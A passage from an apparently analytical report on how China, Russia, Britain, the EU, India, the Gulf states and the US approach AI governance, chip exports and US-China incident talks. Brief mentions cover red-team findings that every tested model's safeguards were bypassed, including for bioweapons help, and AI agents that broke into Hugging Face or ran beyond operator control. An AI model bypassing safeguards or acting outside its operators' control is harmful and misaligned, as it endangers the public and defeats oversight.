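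People who follow Chinese policy disagree about how much weight the passage deserves. Party members generally treat what the journal prints as political guidance, according to Table.Media's *National security* (2026). Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. Others may read it as the journal's own opinion rather than a change in policy. The byline looks like a pen name, which carries less authority than a leader's signature. The warning is one sentence in a long article published three days before Xi met President Trump, when mentioning a shared danger was diplomatically useful. On 27 November Qiushi's website repeated the sentence word for word in a digest of the article, which mainly shows that the editors had not been told to drop it.

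Official media had printed similar ideas before, usually drawing a lesson about the United States. In July Zhong Yan (2026), a commentator on the journal's website, called loss of control a real risk after the Hugging Face break-in and blamed the American habit of leaving AI to the market. Zhong called for faster governance but ruled out refusing to develop the technology. China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) carried an interview headlined "Better slow than sorry", in which Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences argued for putting safety first. State media will evidently let a scientist recommend going slower, but no senior leader has done so, and Chinese companies are trying to go faster. According to jacquesthibs, the developer Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training".

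The Party probably now permits, and perhaps encourages, officials to discuss extinction as a possible result of AI. That makes talks with other governments easier to start, but it does not commit Beijing to anything.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China's main institutional proposal is the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which Premier Li Qiang put forward in July 2025. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). They included Russia, Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Indonesia and Laos, and Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026) also lists Brazil. Iran, Vietnam, Brunei, Georgia, Tanzania, Togo, Sudan and Dominica signed two weeks later, according to Fudan University's *Assistant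 Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By November, WAICO had 38 founding members and China had become the first to ratify the agreement, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). Of the countries named here, only China has a frontier AI developer.

The organisation is independent of the UN, though the agreement commits it to the purposes of the UN Charter. Its main functions are to align technical standards, make countries' systems work together and support open-source software, according to RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), a notice from a group of post-Soviet communications authorities. Neither this list nor the Chinese accounts of the agreement mention a power to inspect companies, test models or punish members.

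WAICO has taken on the IAEA's task of helping countries, but not its other main task, inspection. At the same conference, Xi promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, AI centres for regional groups such as the African Union, and a weather-warning system for 30 countries. China will find it harder to share computing power, the scarcest input, because Huawei cannot meet demand within China.

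Schaefer calls WAICO a deliberate counterweight to Western-led bodies and a way to bring poorer countries onto Chinese technology. She finds the offer more attractive than China's earlier attempts because many governments cannot afford the best American models and dislike following rules they did not write, but she will not be convinced until a broader range of countries joins. António Guterres attended the signing and described the organisation as a natural development of Xi's 2023 initiative. His endorsement was useful to Beijing, but it does not make WAICO part of the UN.

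### Export controls and "small circles"

Chinese officials say the United States uses security as a pretext to hold others back. Xi asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI. Qing Yuan wrote that certain countries had repeatedly imposed unilateral export controls, split the supply chain and bypassed the UN to form club-like "small circles" (小圈子) that ignore the needs of the developing world. Qing Yuan blamed these actions for the failure to cooperate on military AI and joint risk assessments.

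Much of the factual basis is sound. The United States has repeatedly tightened its chip controls, its short-lived diffusion rule favoured a small group of allies, and it voted against appointing the UN's scientific panel on AI.

China's own conduct weakens its objection on principle. In 2025 it restricted rare earth exports to put pressure on Washington. Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, doubts that Beijing would put diversity ahead of its political preferences. For example, she cannot imagine Beijing supporting the language model that Taiwan is building on its own data and in traditional characters. American officials can also argue that some security restrictions are justified whoever imposes them, because a chip sold for weather forecasting can later be used in a military laboratory.

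### Whether Beijing wants arms control

Some American critics think Chinese talk of shared danger is a trap. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, published by the National Institute for Public Policy, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that China wants AI arms control partly because it is behind in both models and hardware and would gain if everyone else slowed down. They say it also expects to cheat, because courts would make American companies obey a treaty while the Party could let Chinese companies ignore it. They cite Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles, Soviet violations during the Cold War and what they see as China's habit of taking the benefits of trade agreements without meeting its obligations.

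The first reason describes a real incentive, because a ceiling on the size of training runs would constrain the leader more than the follower, and every estimate of computing power puts China well behind. But China has not asked for a ceiling. Neither Xi's speech nor the *Qiushi* article proposes a limit on frontier models, and Beijing most often demands an end to export controls, which would speed China up without slowing anyone else down. The Straits Times reported that when Anthropic called for a slower pace in September, the state-run *Global Times* attacked the idea as a Cold War tactic. A government eager to slow its rival might have welcomed it. This evidence is imperfect, because Anthropic's chief executive had proposed coordination among the United States and other democracies, which left China out.

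Dodge and Hochberg argue more persuasively that WAICO is a way to spread technology to China and its partners while Beijing writes the rules. They compare it to Atoms for Peace, which sometimes gave countries knowledge and trained personnel that they later used for weapons. WAICO's stated functions fit this description better than they fit arms control.

The nuclear record on cheating is mixed. China joined the NPT in 1992, and within a few years a Chinese state company sold Pakistan ring magnets for uranium centrifuges at a plant outside IAEA safeguards. In 2002, however, China became the first of the five nuclear-weapon states to bring an Additional Protocol into force. The Soviet record is also less one-sided than Dodge and Hochberg suggest, since the Soviet Union destroyed more than 1,800 missiles under the INF Treaty with American inspectors present. Dodge and Hochberg themselves say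 that other governments knew of Germany's violations of the Versailles treaty but lacked the will to act, so the treaty failed mainly because those governments did not enforce it.

Their point about courts remains strong. A treaty that relied on each country to police its own companies would bind the United States more tightly than China. This is a reason to insist on inspectors, but they also reject inspection, because the same model can draft both a legal brief and a phishing campaign. They recommend strict controls on hardware, including chips "already in the wild". To enforce those controls, American officials would have to find and track the same chips that treaty inspectors would count, without access to Chinese data centres.

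So far, the Chinese government seems to want technology, customers and a say in the rules more than limits on AI. Its willingness to comply with limits is untested, because it has not said which inspections it would accept in its data centres.

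## 2023 to 2026: Russia, Britain, the European Union, India and the Gulf states

Most other governments depend on AI that American or Chinese companies control. In the 1950s a state without the bomb could build its own, rely on an ally's, or accept civilian nuclear technology on the supplier's terms. Governments now face similar choices about AI, though few compare it to nuclear weapons as often as Americans do.

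### Russia

In November 2025 Alexander Vedyakhin, second in command at the state-controlled bank Sberbank, said that AI was "like a nuclear project" and that countries with their own large language models were forming a new "nuclear club". Sberbank and the technology company Yandex are Russia's main AI developers. *New AI club will bestow nuclear-like power on the winners* (Bryanski, 2025) reports that Vedyakhin counted Russia among seven countries with home-grown AI. He wanted two or three original Russian models for public services, health and education, where officials may not upload confidential data to a foreign system.

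Membership of this club means less than membership of the nuclear club, because a language model well behind the frontier does not deter other states. Vedyakhin said "retrained foreign models" do not count towards membership, though outsiders may struggle to tell how much a developer has borrowed. He also admitted that sanctions limit Russia's computing power and that the gap with the leaders would probably grow.

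Vladimir Putin said in 2017 that the leader in AI would rule the world, but since 2023 he has talked mostly about sovereignty. In November 2023 he called Western models "xenophobic" and accused them of cancelling Russian culture, according to Meduza's *‘Cancellation in the digital space’* (2023). In April 2026 he told officials that Russia needs its own language models to guarantee its security and defence, though he also wanted developers to use open libraries from abroad (TASS's *Russia needs to develop its own LLMs to guarantee its progress*). He has ordered a national plan for introducing generative AI. The target is a contribution of more than 11 trillion roubles to GDP by 2030, according to the law firm KKMP's *Establishment of a headquarters in Russia to lead the AI industry*.

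In a speech on 26 November 2026, Putin said Russia must never be in a position where someone "presses a button" and everything stops working. He wanted Russia to set its own requirements for the safety and behaviour of its models. He also warned, according to Sputnik's *Russia Will Strive to Ensure That AI Adoption More Widespread* (2026), that the most advanced models need huge investments, that their commercial success is probably not guaranteed, and that banks lending to such projects are taking a risk. This caution may be economically sound, but it is also convenient for Russia, which cannot buy enough chips.

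When Putin links AI with nuclear technology, he is usually talking about electricity. Lenta.ru reported that he told officials to develop large and small nuclear plants to power AI, a week after he named Russia's lead in civilian nuclear technology as an advantage in AI. Sputnik's English version of the November speech quotes him calling AI a potentially more powerful "weapon", but RT quoted the Russian word as *орудие*, which here means something closer to "tool". He also said people could use it to create as well as to do harm. In August he had said he never feared threats from AI, according to RIA Novosti.

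The Kremlin nevertheless plans to use AI widely in its 2027–2036 armaments programme, which lists strategic nuclear forces among its priorities (TASS's *Russia plans to widely use AI technologies in weapons systems*). Its diplomats have opposed most attempts to restrict such uses through the UN General Assembly. On 1 December 2025 the Assembly passed a resolution on the risks of putting AI into the systems that command nuclear weapons. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, and Russia voted against, according to RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore. Russia and the United States also opposed a resolution on military AI in general, which provided for three days of talks in 2026. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that American diplomats said the resolution risked leading to a global governance regime.

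Russian diplomats have said that the proper forum for autonomous weapons is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose members decide by consensus. In 2023 they objected that a General Assembly resolution would undermine it, according to the United Nations. But in November 2025 Russia opposed a resolution that asked the convention's members to finish the elements of an agreement, which passed in committee by 156 votes to 5 (Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*). Russia therefore seems to care less about the forum than about keeping a veto or avoiding limits altogether.

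Russia has promoted its own UN text on AI, which a committee approved in November 2026 by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it. The text covers human rights throughout the life of an AI system and leaves out military uses, according to Kommersant. The text complements an effort to sell sovereign models. Vedyakhin told Reuters in June that such a model would at first be "slower and not as smart" as leading foreign ones but would match its buyers' values. Putin has shown a little more interest in limits when he can discuss them with equals. After meeting Presidents Trump and Xi on 19 November, he said all three agreed that some uses of AI needed attention to prevent security threats, RT reported.

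### Britain

The British government has no plan to build its own frontier model. Google DeepMind is in London, but Google has owned it since 2014 and decides what it builds. The country's largest public AI computer, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia chips roughly as powerful as H100s, which give it about 0.4% of the capacity of Colossus 2. The government wants to increase public AI computing twentyfold by 2030, but twenty Isambards would have only about 7% of Colossus 2's current capacity.

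British ministers mostly present AI as a source of economic growth. Keir Starmer, then prime minister, said in January 2025 that he wanted to "mainline AI into the veins" of the country. Nuclear comparisons were more common in 2023, when Rishi Sunak supported an IAEA for AI and hosted the Bletchley summit. They have been rare since.

Britain has instead tried to gain influence by knowing more about frontier models than other governments do. Its AI Security Institute employs many specialists who could work at the companies they test. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 described tests of more than 30 models. Its experts found ways round the safeguards of every system they attacked, but the work was getting harder. For two models released six months apart, the time needed to unlock help with biological weapons rose from about ten minutes to more than seven hours. Ministers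 can learn more about whether safeguards are improving from such tests than from companies' assurances.

The weakness of this approach is that the institute needs the companies' consent, which Washington can overrule. Britain had a similar problem with nuclear weapons. Its scientists helped to start the Manhattan Project, but the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 stopped the United States from sharing nuclear secrets even with allies. Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, decided that Britain must have a bomb of its own "whatever it costs". Full co-operation resumed only in 1958, after Britain had tested a hydrogen bomb. The export order of June 2026 barred all foreigners from two Anthropic models for eighteen days, and British officials had no frontier model to fall back on. Their access depends on Washington valuing their expertise enough to keep sharing.

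Britain favours international principles on human control of AI, most recently in Prime Minister Andy Burnham's proposed Manchester Compact. It is less willing to let the UN discuss Britain's own nuclear deterrent. In 2022 Britain, France and the United States promised to keep people in control of every decision to use nuclear weapons, yet all three voted against the December 2025 resolution. They may have agreed with the resolution's aim but not wanted states without nuclear weapons to supervise how they pursued it.

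### The European Union and France

The European Union's main AI law, the AI Act, came into force in August 2024 and treats AI as a product that must be safe to sell. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce the risks it finds, protect the weights and report serious incidents. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order it to withdraw a model from the European market.

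These legal powers are stronger than those of any American testing body, but they are more like the power to recall a faulty car than the IAEA's right to inspect a nuclear plant. A developer can avoid them by not selling in Europe, and nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded. The Act also exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, where the nuclear comparison is strongest. The Council of Europe's AI convention, which the EU signed in September 2024, protects human rights and democracy but also leaves out national defence.

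Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, quoted the 2023 statement on extinction and nuclear war to the European Parliament that September. She responded to it by proposing a scientific panel like the IPCC. President Macron of France usually mentions nuclear technology as a source of clean power for data centres. "Plug, baby, plug," he told investors at the Paris summit in February 2025. Mistral, Europe's leading developer of large models, is a private French company. It publishes the weights of many of its models and supplies the French armed forces.

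### A CERN for AI

European officials prefer CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, to the Manhattan Project as a nuclear-age precedent for AI. Twelve governments founded CERN in the early 1950s to rebuild European science after the war. Under its convention, it has "no concern with work for military requirements" and must make its results generally available. The research network CLAIRE has promoted a European AI hub on this model since 2018.

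Von der Leyen took up the phrase in February 2025, when she announced a €20 billion fund for AI gigafactories and called the partnership "akin to a CERN for AI". Each gigafactory would have about 100,000 advanced chips. By June the Commission had received 76 expressions of interest from 16 countries. If each site bought Nvidia's B300s, which count as about 2.5 H100s each under the American scoring rule, it would have the equivalent of about 250,000 H100s. Five sites would have about 1.25 million, still fewer than Colossus 2 alone had in November 2026.

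The gigafactories would also work differently from CERN, which has one scientific programme, a permanent staff and a budget that its member states approve. A gigafactory is a data centre funded jointly by public bodies and companies, and its customers decide what to train. In January 2025 the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, outlined an institution closer to CERN, with its own researchers and a mission to develop trustworthy general-purpose AI. It put the cost at €30–35 billion over the first three years, most of it for compute.

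Such a laboratory could pay for safety research that companies neglect, and rivals would find it less threatening than a secret American project. Soviet physicists worked at CERN during the Cold War. But openness would be harder for an AI laboratory than for CERN, which can publish everything because nobody can make a weapon from a measurement of the Higgs boson. A laboratory that trained a model as good at hacking as Claude Mythos would have to decide whether to release the weights. Publishing them would spread the capability to everyone, while keeping them would require guards, vetted staff and rules about which governments had access, and the laboratory would start to resemble the secret American project it was meant to replace.

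Even if the laboratory withheld only its most dangerous models, an outside body would have to check what it withheld. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has therefore suggested pairing a research organisation modelled on CERN with an inspection agency modelled on the IAEA.

Europe has a precedent for tighter control in Euratom, created in 1957. Euratom has its own inspectors and, under its treaty, formally owns the fissile material used for civilian purposes in its member states, an arrangement the European Commission has not proposed for AI chips.

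### India

Indian governments have always objected to the NPT's two classes of member. In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The main nuclear exporters then formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to tighten export controls. India tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and that year Jaswant Singh, who soon became foreign minister, called the system "nuclear apartheid".

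Technology denial extended to computers in the 1980s, when Washington refused to sell India the Cray supercomputer it wanted and offered a less powerful one. In 1988 India set up its own centre for advanced computing, which produced a parallel supercomputer three years later. Indians often cite this as proof that denial can make a country self-reliant, though it did not give India a chip industry. In January 2025 the American diffusion rule put India in its middle tier, which revived Indian complaints about technology denial.

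India can also draw a more encouraging lesson from nuclear history. In 2008 the United States persuaded the Nuclear Suppliers Group to exempt India from its main restrictions. India put its civilian reactors under IAEA safeguards but kept its weapons and never signed the NPT. It had become too useful a partner to exclude. Something similar may be happening with AI. The diffusion rule never took full effect. India's government had long complained about suppliers' clubs, but in February 2026 it joined one, Pax Silica, an American-led group that co-operates on supply chains for chips and other AI inputs.

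Private companies build India's models with government help. Under the IndiaAI Mission, worth about $1.2 billion over five years, developers can rent some 38,000 processors at subsidised prices. The start-up Sarvam used this support to build a model with 105 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model's weights. The government controls the subsidised computing and large public datasets, but not the companies.

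At the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi that February, Prime Minister Narendra Modi said that some countries and companies regarded AI as a strategic asset to develop in secret, and that India believed the world would benefit only if they shared it. This position suits India, which gains more from free models than it could earn by restricting access to its own. The United States and China both endorsed the summit's declaration, which was broad and voluntary, dealt largely with access and development, and required little of them. Michael Kratsios, the American delegate, said at the summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI.

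Indian officials sometimes make the nuclear comparison. In October 2024 the foreign minister, Subrahmanyam Jaishankar, said AI could be as dangerous to the world as nuclear weapons had been, but he did not propose a treaty. Like China and Pakistan, India abstained on the December 2025 resolution about AI in nuclear command. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3*, published by the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, describes the resolution as a cautious step towards reducing risk, but one still limited by the divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states.

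### The Gulf chip agreements

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia have money, land and cheap energy, but they need American chips. Both governments treat AI as an industry that could replace some of their income from oil. The main developer in the UAE is G42, whose chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the national security adviser. State-backed institutes in Abu Dhabi publish the Falcon and K2 models. The Saudi crown prince chairs Humain, the national AI company, which belongs to the country's sovereign wealth fund.

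Neither government uses the nuclear comparison much. Omar Al Olama, the UAE's AI minister, more often cites the Ottoman restrictions on printing, which he blames for the region's later backwardness. He sees adopting a technology too late as the main danger.

American officials made the Emirati AI company G42 choose between American and Chinese suppliers. G42 agreed to remove its Huawei equipment, and in April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it under security assurances that the American and Emirati governments supported. In May 2025 President Trump announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, where American companies would run much of the computing. The UAE promised to align its security rules with Washington's, prevent the diversion of chips and invest in American data centres. A preliminary agreement reportedly allowed it to import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year.

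The first official approvals were smaller. In November 2025 the Commerce Department let G42 and Humain each buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips, subject to security and reporting requirements. Under the American scoring rule, that equals about 87,500 H100s for each company, well above the diffusion rule's limit for a middle-tier country. The Trump administration thus replaced a published quota with deals that favoured governments could negotiate individually. The November 2026 rule preserved the administration's power to make such deals by again requiring licences for the Gulf.

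This looks much like Atoms for Peace. From the mid-1950s the United States supplied dozens of countries with research reactors and fuel in return for inspection rights and promises of peaceful use. It also wanted to win those countries over before the Soviet Union did, just as it now wants to keep Gulf data centres from running on Huawei chips. The main financial difference is that the Gulf states pay the full price and also invest in the United States, which gives them more bargaining power than most reactor buyers had.

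The UAE's 2009 nuclear agreement is an even closer precedent. In return for American nuclear trade, the UAE gave up enriching uranium and reprocessing spent fuel, the two ways to make material for a bomb. Saudi Arabia spent years refusing the same terms. The chip agreements contain no equivalent promise not to build frontier AI models, and both countries are training their own models.

Supporters say that chips are safer to export than reactors because the supplier keeps leverage over the buyer. Nvidia's customers need replacements every few years, and an American cloud company can cut off a user at once. But a data centre can produce model weights that remain useful after chip deliveries stop, much as a reactor produces plutonium. The agreements therefore give the United States much more control over a foreign state's AI when American companies run the chips than when G42 or Humain does.

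They also place important computing within reach of a hostile neighbour. In March 2026 Iranian drones hit Amazon data centres in the UAE. The attack was part of a wider war and was not aimed at stopping superintelligence, but it showed that the physical sabotage MAIM relies on is possible without nuclear weapons, at least against a small state.

### Proposals for middle powers

At Davos in January 2026, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, urged middle powers to act together. These are states with some international influence that cannot match the United States or China on their own. On AI, he wanted democracies to co-operate so that they would not be "forced to choose between hegemons and hyperscalers" (giant cloud companies).

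One way would be to build a frontier model jointly. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), co-written by Yoshua Bengio, proposes that middle powers pool their talent, data and computing. Raising enough money would be difficult but perhaps not impossible. The EU, Britain, Japan, Canada and South Korea have a combined GDP of roughly $33 trillion. Spending 0.4% of it, the Manhattan Project's share of American GDP at its peak, would provide about $130 billion a year, a little over a sixth of what four American companies planned to spend in 2026. That might pay for a respectable second-rank developer. Governments would still have to agree on where to put the data centres and whose companies got the contracts. Similar disputes have delayed many joint European weapons projects.

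Middle powers could instead use their control of supplies that others need as leverage. The Netherlands has ASML, Germany makes the mirrors for ASML's chipmaking machines, South Korea makes most high-bandwidth memory, and Japan supplies essential chemicals and tools. Together they could stop the growth of American AI within a few years, and they might demand access to models or a say in safety rules in return for continued supplies. But Washington has similar power over them, because ASML's most advanced machines use light sources made in California and nearly all these states rely on American military protection. A threat to withhold supplies would be most credible if they asked for a small concession, such as guaranteed access for their testers.

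Andrea Miotti, a co-author of the MAGIC proposal, and three colleagues have suggested a much more ambitious coalition to prevent superintelligence. Its members would renounce superintelligence, restrict trade in AI inputs with non-members, and protect one another against retaliation. Members would thus have a role that most treaty proposals give only to the two leading powers. But to join, governments that now compete for American chips would have to risk losing them over a danger that many of their own officials doubt.

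Smaller states have influenced nuclear arms control before. In 1958 Ireland began the campaign that led to the NPT, and the General Assembly adopted Ireland's resolution unanimously in 1961. The superpowers negotiated the treaty once they saw that it suited them both. In 2017, by contrast, 122 states adopted a treaty banning nuclear weapons, and no nuclear-armed state has joined it. The vote on AI in nuclear command was closer to the 2017 case. RSIS found that every nuclear-armed state opposed the resolution or abstained. Middle powers can probably put a proposal on the agenda and work out its details, but it will bind the leading developers only if Washington and Beijing come to want it too.

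| | What AI is taken to be | Who builds it | What the state controls | Official nuclear comparison | International limits supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | A basis of sovereignty | Sberbank and Yandex | Sberbank; access to state data | From a state bank's deputy head; Putin speaks of nuclear power | Principles for civilian AI |
| Britain | A source of growth, with risks to test | Mainly Google DeepMind | Testing institute; public computers | In 2023, rarely since | Principles on human control |
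| EU and France | A product that must be safe | Mistral and smaller companies | Access to the EU market | As a danger in 2023; CERN is the preferred model | Human rights convention |
| India | A shared tool for development | Start-ups such as Sarvam | Subsidised chips; public data | Occasional, as a warning | Voluntary principles |
| UAE | An industry to follow oil | G42 and state-backed institutes | Leading developers; land and energy | Little use | Security terms agreed with Washington |
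| Saudi Arabia | An industry to follow oil | Humain | Humain; land and energy | Little use | Security terms agreed with Washington |
| United States | An industry and a security matter | Private companies | Chip exports; model exports in an emergency | Frequent, to the Manhattan Project | Opposes a UN regime |
| China | A strategic technology to spread widely | Mostly private companies | Rules on companies' use of AI | Its own bomb programme, as a lesson in self-reliance | Human control, without compute limits |

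## 2024 to 2026: US-China talks and the British compact proposal

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The talks produced no joint statement, project or set of rules, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, partly blame the make-up of the delegations and want each side to pair senior officials with real technical experts in future. In August 2024 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, held talks in Beijing at which the two governments agreed to a second round, according to Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue*. That round never took place.

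### What each government put on record

Biden and Xi Jinping reached one agreement on AI, in Lima on 16 November 2024. According to the White House, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". China's foreign ministry published almost the same sentence. The agreement required little change from either government, since neither is known to have planned to let a machine launch its missiles. It also covers only the final decision, so both remain free to use AI to detect an attack, pick targets or draft the options for a president to choose from.

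President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026 and agreed with Xi to set up a new dialogue on AI between the two governments. According to Lonergan's *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng at JPMorgan Chase's offices in New York shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington in September. American officials proposed a dialogue through which each country would notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security. China's commerce ministry said on 24 September that the two sides had just held their "first dialogue" on AI as part of their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The ministry evidently did not count the earlier talks in Geneva.

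After the state visit of 23 to 25 September, the two governments published nearly identical texts, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints together. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange "by November 2026", and "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The official Chinese list, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), uses "AI" instead of "SI" and schedules the next exchange "in November 2026". The White House said the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese list does not contain it. In a separate account of the presidents' meeting, which Lonergan quotes, China's government added that "AI must be kept under human control".

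Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after *Qiushi* had warned of AI risks to human survival. Trump said they had agreed that "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, while China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's December column *The AI arms race has a new front*. Trump also said they had discussed superintelligence, without defining it, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). His government now uses "Super Intelligence" for AI in general, so it is hard to know whether he meant that or superintelligence specifically. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that he told other Asia-Pacific leaders the same day that the United States opposed global regulation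 of AI.

Bessent made the most specific claim a day later. According to Faisal (2026), in *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*, he told CNBC that the presidents had agreed on human involvement in "any military decisions that SI makes", and that SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) found no mention of this agreement in written statements from either side. The two parts of Bessent's statement also differ in scope, since a rule for "any" military decision would cover a drone that picks its own target in the last seconds of flight, while a rule for "major" actions probably would not. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work.

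The dialogue session promised for November apparently did not take place, as neither government had announced one by early December. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that on 11 November Bessent described the dialogue as established and said the two countries were still setting up the warning channel. Officials could argue that the presidents' conversation in Shenzhen counted as the session, because the September texts promised only an "exchange". But such a conversation is a poor substitute for a meeting of the specialists who would have to work out what the channel is for.

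### Arms control or confidence-building

Arms control means limits that rivals agree to place on making, holding or using weapons. The table compares the American and Chinese steps with New START, which was clearly arms control.

| Step | What it limits | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| New START (2010) | 1,550 deployed warheads each | Inspectors, satellites, data exchanges | Complaint to a joint commission; the other side may withdraw |
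| Statement on nuclear weapons (2024) | Any AI role in the final decision to use them | Nobody | Nothing specified |
| AI dialogue (2026) | Nothing | Nobody | Nothing specified |
| Incident channel (2026) | Nothing | Nobody | Nothing specified |
| Military understanding (2026) | Autonomous AI in "major" actions, by Bessent's account | Nobody | Nothing specified |

The 2024 statement and the military understanding come closest to arms control, because each contains a limit on use. Arms control does not always require inspections or a treaty. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors, though the Soviet Union took advantage of this to run a huge secret weapons programme. In the autumn of 1991, George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev each announced that they would withdraw most of their short-range nuclear weapons, and both countries then removed thousands of them. But both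 leaders said publicly which weapons they meant. Bessent described the military understanding in a television interview, and nobody outside the two governments can tell what would violate it.

Lonergan, who studies cyber conflict, classes the September steps as confidence-building measures rather than arms control. They include no verification or enforcement, and they would not restrain either country's AI development or change the balance between the two. But she says they could make the rivals more transparent to each other and reduce the risk of accidental escalation. She thinks both governments have reason to want such measures even while they race. China's government warned in a 2021 position paper that military AI could deepen "strategic miscalculation", and American officials also worry about AI in decisions on nuclear weapons.

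Her classification is right and should lower expectations, but the steps are not worthless. The Washington–Moscow hotline also set no limits. But in 1963 the two governments put its details in writing, including the cable route through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, a backup radio link through Tangier, and the number of teleprinters at each end. The AI channel had no published design ten weeks after its announcement.

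The hotline also had the simpler job of letting two leaders talk during a crisis they both knew about. An AI incident channel would have to carry news that the other side may not have. A closer precedent is the 1971 American-Soviet agreement on reducing the risk of nuclear war, which requires each side to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and could lead to war.

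### What an incident channel would need

IAPS's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes a way for the channel to work. The two countries would agree on shared definitions, exchange information routinely, set procedures for notification, and review incidents together afterwards, with named agencies in charge of each task. In IAPS's view, past dialogues between Washington and Beijing have lasted when meetings were regular, the subject was narrow and both sides benefited.

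A reportable accident is harder to define for AI than for nuclear weapons. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, both companies were American, so Washington might have seen no reason to tell Beijing. If the same agents had broken into a Chinese cloud company, China's security services could easily have mistaken the accident for an American attack, and an early warning would have been valuable. A definition that covers every model that misbehaves in a test would produce more reports than officials could handle. One workable rule would follow the 1971 agreement and define accidents by their consequences, for example by requiring a warning whenever an AI system that its operators cannot stop is acting on networks in the other country.

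Each side would also need an office that answers at any hour and can reach the people who decide whether an intrusion is an attack. So far treasury and trade officials have run the talks. In Washington the Director of National Intelligence now leads the Super Intelligence Force, and in Beijing the internet regulator and the security ministry both have a claim to the subject. Another drawback of keeping AI inside the trade consultations is that a quarrel over tariffs could close the channel. China cut several military contacts in 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and in February 2023 its defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. In September 2026 the two armed forces agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua.

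Companies will usually learn of an incident before their government does. California's frontier AI law gives developers up to 15 days to report most critical safety incidents to the state, which is far too long for a warning meant to prevent retaliation.

The hardest requirement to meet is giving governments a reason to report incidents. Suppose a government loses 10 points through embarrassment and exposed weaknesses if it admits an incident, and 50 if it hides the incident and the other side finds out. It then loses less on average by hiding the incident if the chance of discovery is below 20% (10 ÷ 50). After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, the Soviet government kept silent for two days, until Swedish instruments picked up the fallout. Five months later, governments adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents. They could accept it fairly easily because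 fallout that crosses a border is nearly impossible to hide. An AI company, however, can often hide a runaway agent or pass off its actions as the work of criminals. Governments are therefore most likely to use the channel to warn of incidents that the other country would notice anyway.

Even those warnings would be useful only if the other side believed them. A government whose hackers had been caught could claim that an AI agent had acted on its own. Sharing the agent's records would help settle the matter, but a rival might also learn from them how the system works.

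### The case for an AI détente

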